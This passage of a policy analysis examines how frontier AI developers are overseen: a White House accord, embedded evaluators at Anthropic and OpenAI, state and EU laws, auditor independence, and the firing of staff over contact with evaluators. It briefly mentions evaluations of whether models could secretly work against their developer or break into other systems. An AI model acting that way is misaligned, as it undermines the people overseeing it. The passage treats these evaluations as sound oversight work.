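- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and to stop them from breaking into other systems.
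- An internal team to make sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive reports from both the internal and outside reviewers.

This structure is sensible, and its second layer is close to internal audit. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) places the team in that layer under the company but doesn't specify whether managers can dismiss its members. The board committee is supposed to be independent, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg could use his votes to replace its members.

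Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not set up a common auditor or a single method of testing. Desai objects that the accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep the promise with a thorough audit, and another with a narrow audit by the consultants who designed its controls.

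The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws". A federal task force announced on 4 October was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline would therefore fall in early February 2027.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

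Earlier that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, which is too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face attack. They also learn little about whether the company monitors its own use of a model or how it responds to warning signs. Apollo sells this kind of work, but the Hugging Face attack supports its argument.

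Anthropic was the first to grant this access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, had begun to receive it and would publish its findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block publication. It can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data or details of a model's design, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a cut was justified.

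SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews than some other evaluators and needs permission to publish. Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a more obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

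OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms, which give each evaluator the access its project needs, fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

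Under Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

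| Measure | Who is covered | Who must be independent of whom | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Risk monitor from research and product managers; relaxed for small firms | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | No requirement | Framework and model reports | $1 million per violation |
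| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No requirement | Framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other | Framework, model reports and redacted audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Auditor and board committee, with no definition | No requirement | None |
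| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding its equity | METR's findings, with limited cuts | None |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Set by contract | Two reports, with cuts for confidentiality | None |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales for a developer with $500 million in revenue. The total fine depends heavily on what counts as one violation, which Stelling and colleagues consider unclear in California's law.

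### Which developers the thresholds leave out

The state laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU figure. If a rented chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, that much training would cost about $140 million. A company that builds chatbots on another developer's model, or trains only a small model of its own, has no duties under these laws.

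Most of the duties apply only to developers that also have yearly revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies. In Illinois, a developer with a big enough model but less revenue must publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents within 72 hours and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework or an audit. The act's main penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it isn't clear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to report an incident.

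At the same invented prices, training a model at the EU's threshold would cost about $14 million, which a start-up with 25 staff might well raise. EU rules are therefore more likely to cover a developer with one dominant founder, although the EU's code relaxes its rules on separating roles for such a developer.

There is a good case for sparing small firms these requirements. The $36,000 audit above would cost a company with $2 million in sales 1.8% of its revenue, and the full audit that large developers need would cost far more. If only the biggest companies can afford to comply, the rules may also protect them from competition. Desai wants requirements to match the risk, and warns that audits too expensive for smaller developers would leave gaps in the market.

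Revenue is a poor measure of risk. A start-up could raise billions from investors, train a highly capable model and sell nothing for two years. It would escape the Illinois audit just when its founder was likely to have the most power and the fewest colleagues able to object. Model size is a better measure, although a size threshold can exclude a small model with a dangerous specialised ability.

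A reasonable compromise would be to decide whether a developer needs an independent check based on its model, and how much checking it needs based on its size. A small developer above the threshold could have one outside director and a short yearly audit, while a large one would need a committee and a department. The FAA did something similar when it exempted lone pilots from paperwork designed for organizations with staff but still required them to manage risks.

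### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer hires an auditor each year, and no clause stops it from replacing a strict one with a lenient one. The ban on financial interests may not cover ordinary consulting work. It is unclear, for example, whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would disqualify an auditor.

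Illinois could reduce the problem by choosing the auditors itself. The act already charges large developers for the cost of administering it, and the legislature could raise the fee to pay for audits. The state would then need officials who can recognise a good AI auditor, and who may be hard to recruit. Letting the board's independent committee choose would be simpler, but the quality of the choice would depend on the quality of the committee.

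Embedded evaluators rely on the developer for continued access. Apollo's project at OpenAI ends after four months, and OpenAI can decide whether to invite it back. METR has more freedom to criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic grants it access voluntarily. Non-profits that fund their own work don't depend on the developer's fees, but they may still be reluctant to risk losing access that few others have.

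Auditors also have limited time. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a fair objection to treating METR's work as a complete audit, but six people could still learn a lot by following a few important decisions closely.

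Auditors would need to see how managers made their decisions. The Illinois auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary", which should include test results and approval forms. The act gives no explicit right to interview staff or attend meetings, so an auditor might read that the chief executive approved a release without learning that the head of testing had urged him not to. METR, as a risk assessor, can talk to Anthropic's staff and use the company's internal tools, but that kind of access may not extend to private conversations between the chief executive and the board.

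Employees must also feel safe talking to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which appears to reproduce a CNBC article. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to working with outside assessors.

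Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dispute would make staff who don't know what they may share less willing to talk to evaluators. A developer should give every employee a written list of what they can tell an evaluator without asking a manager, and have its board review any dismissal that involves such a conversation.
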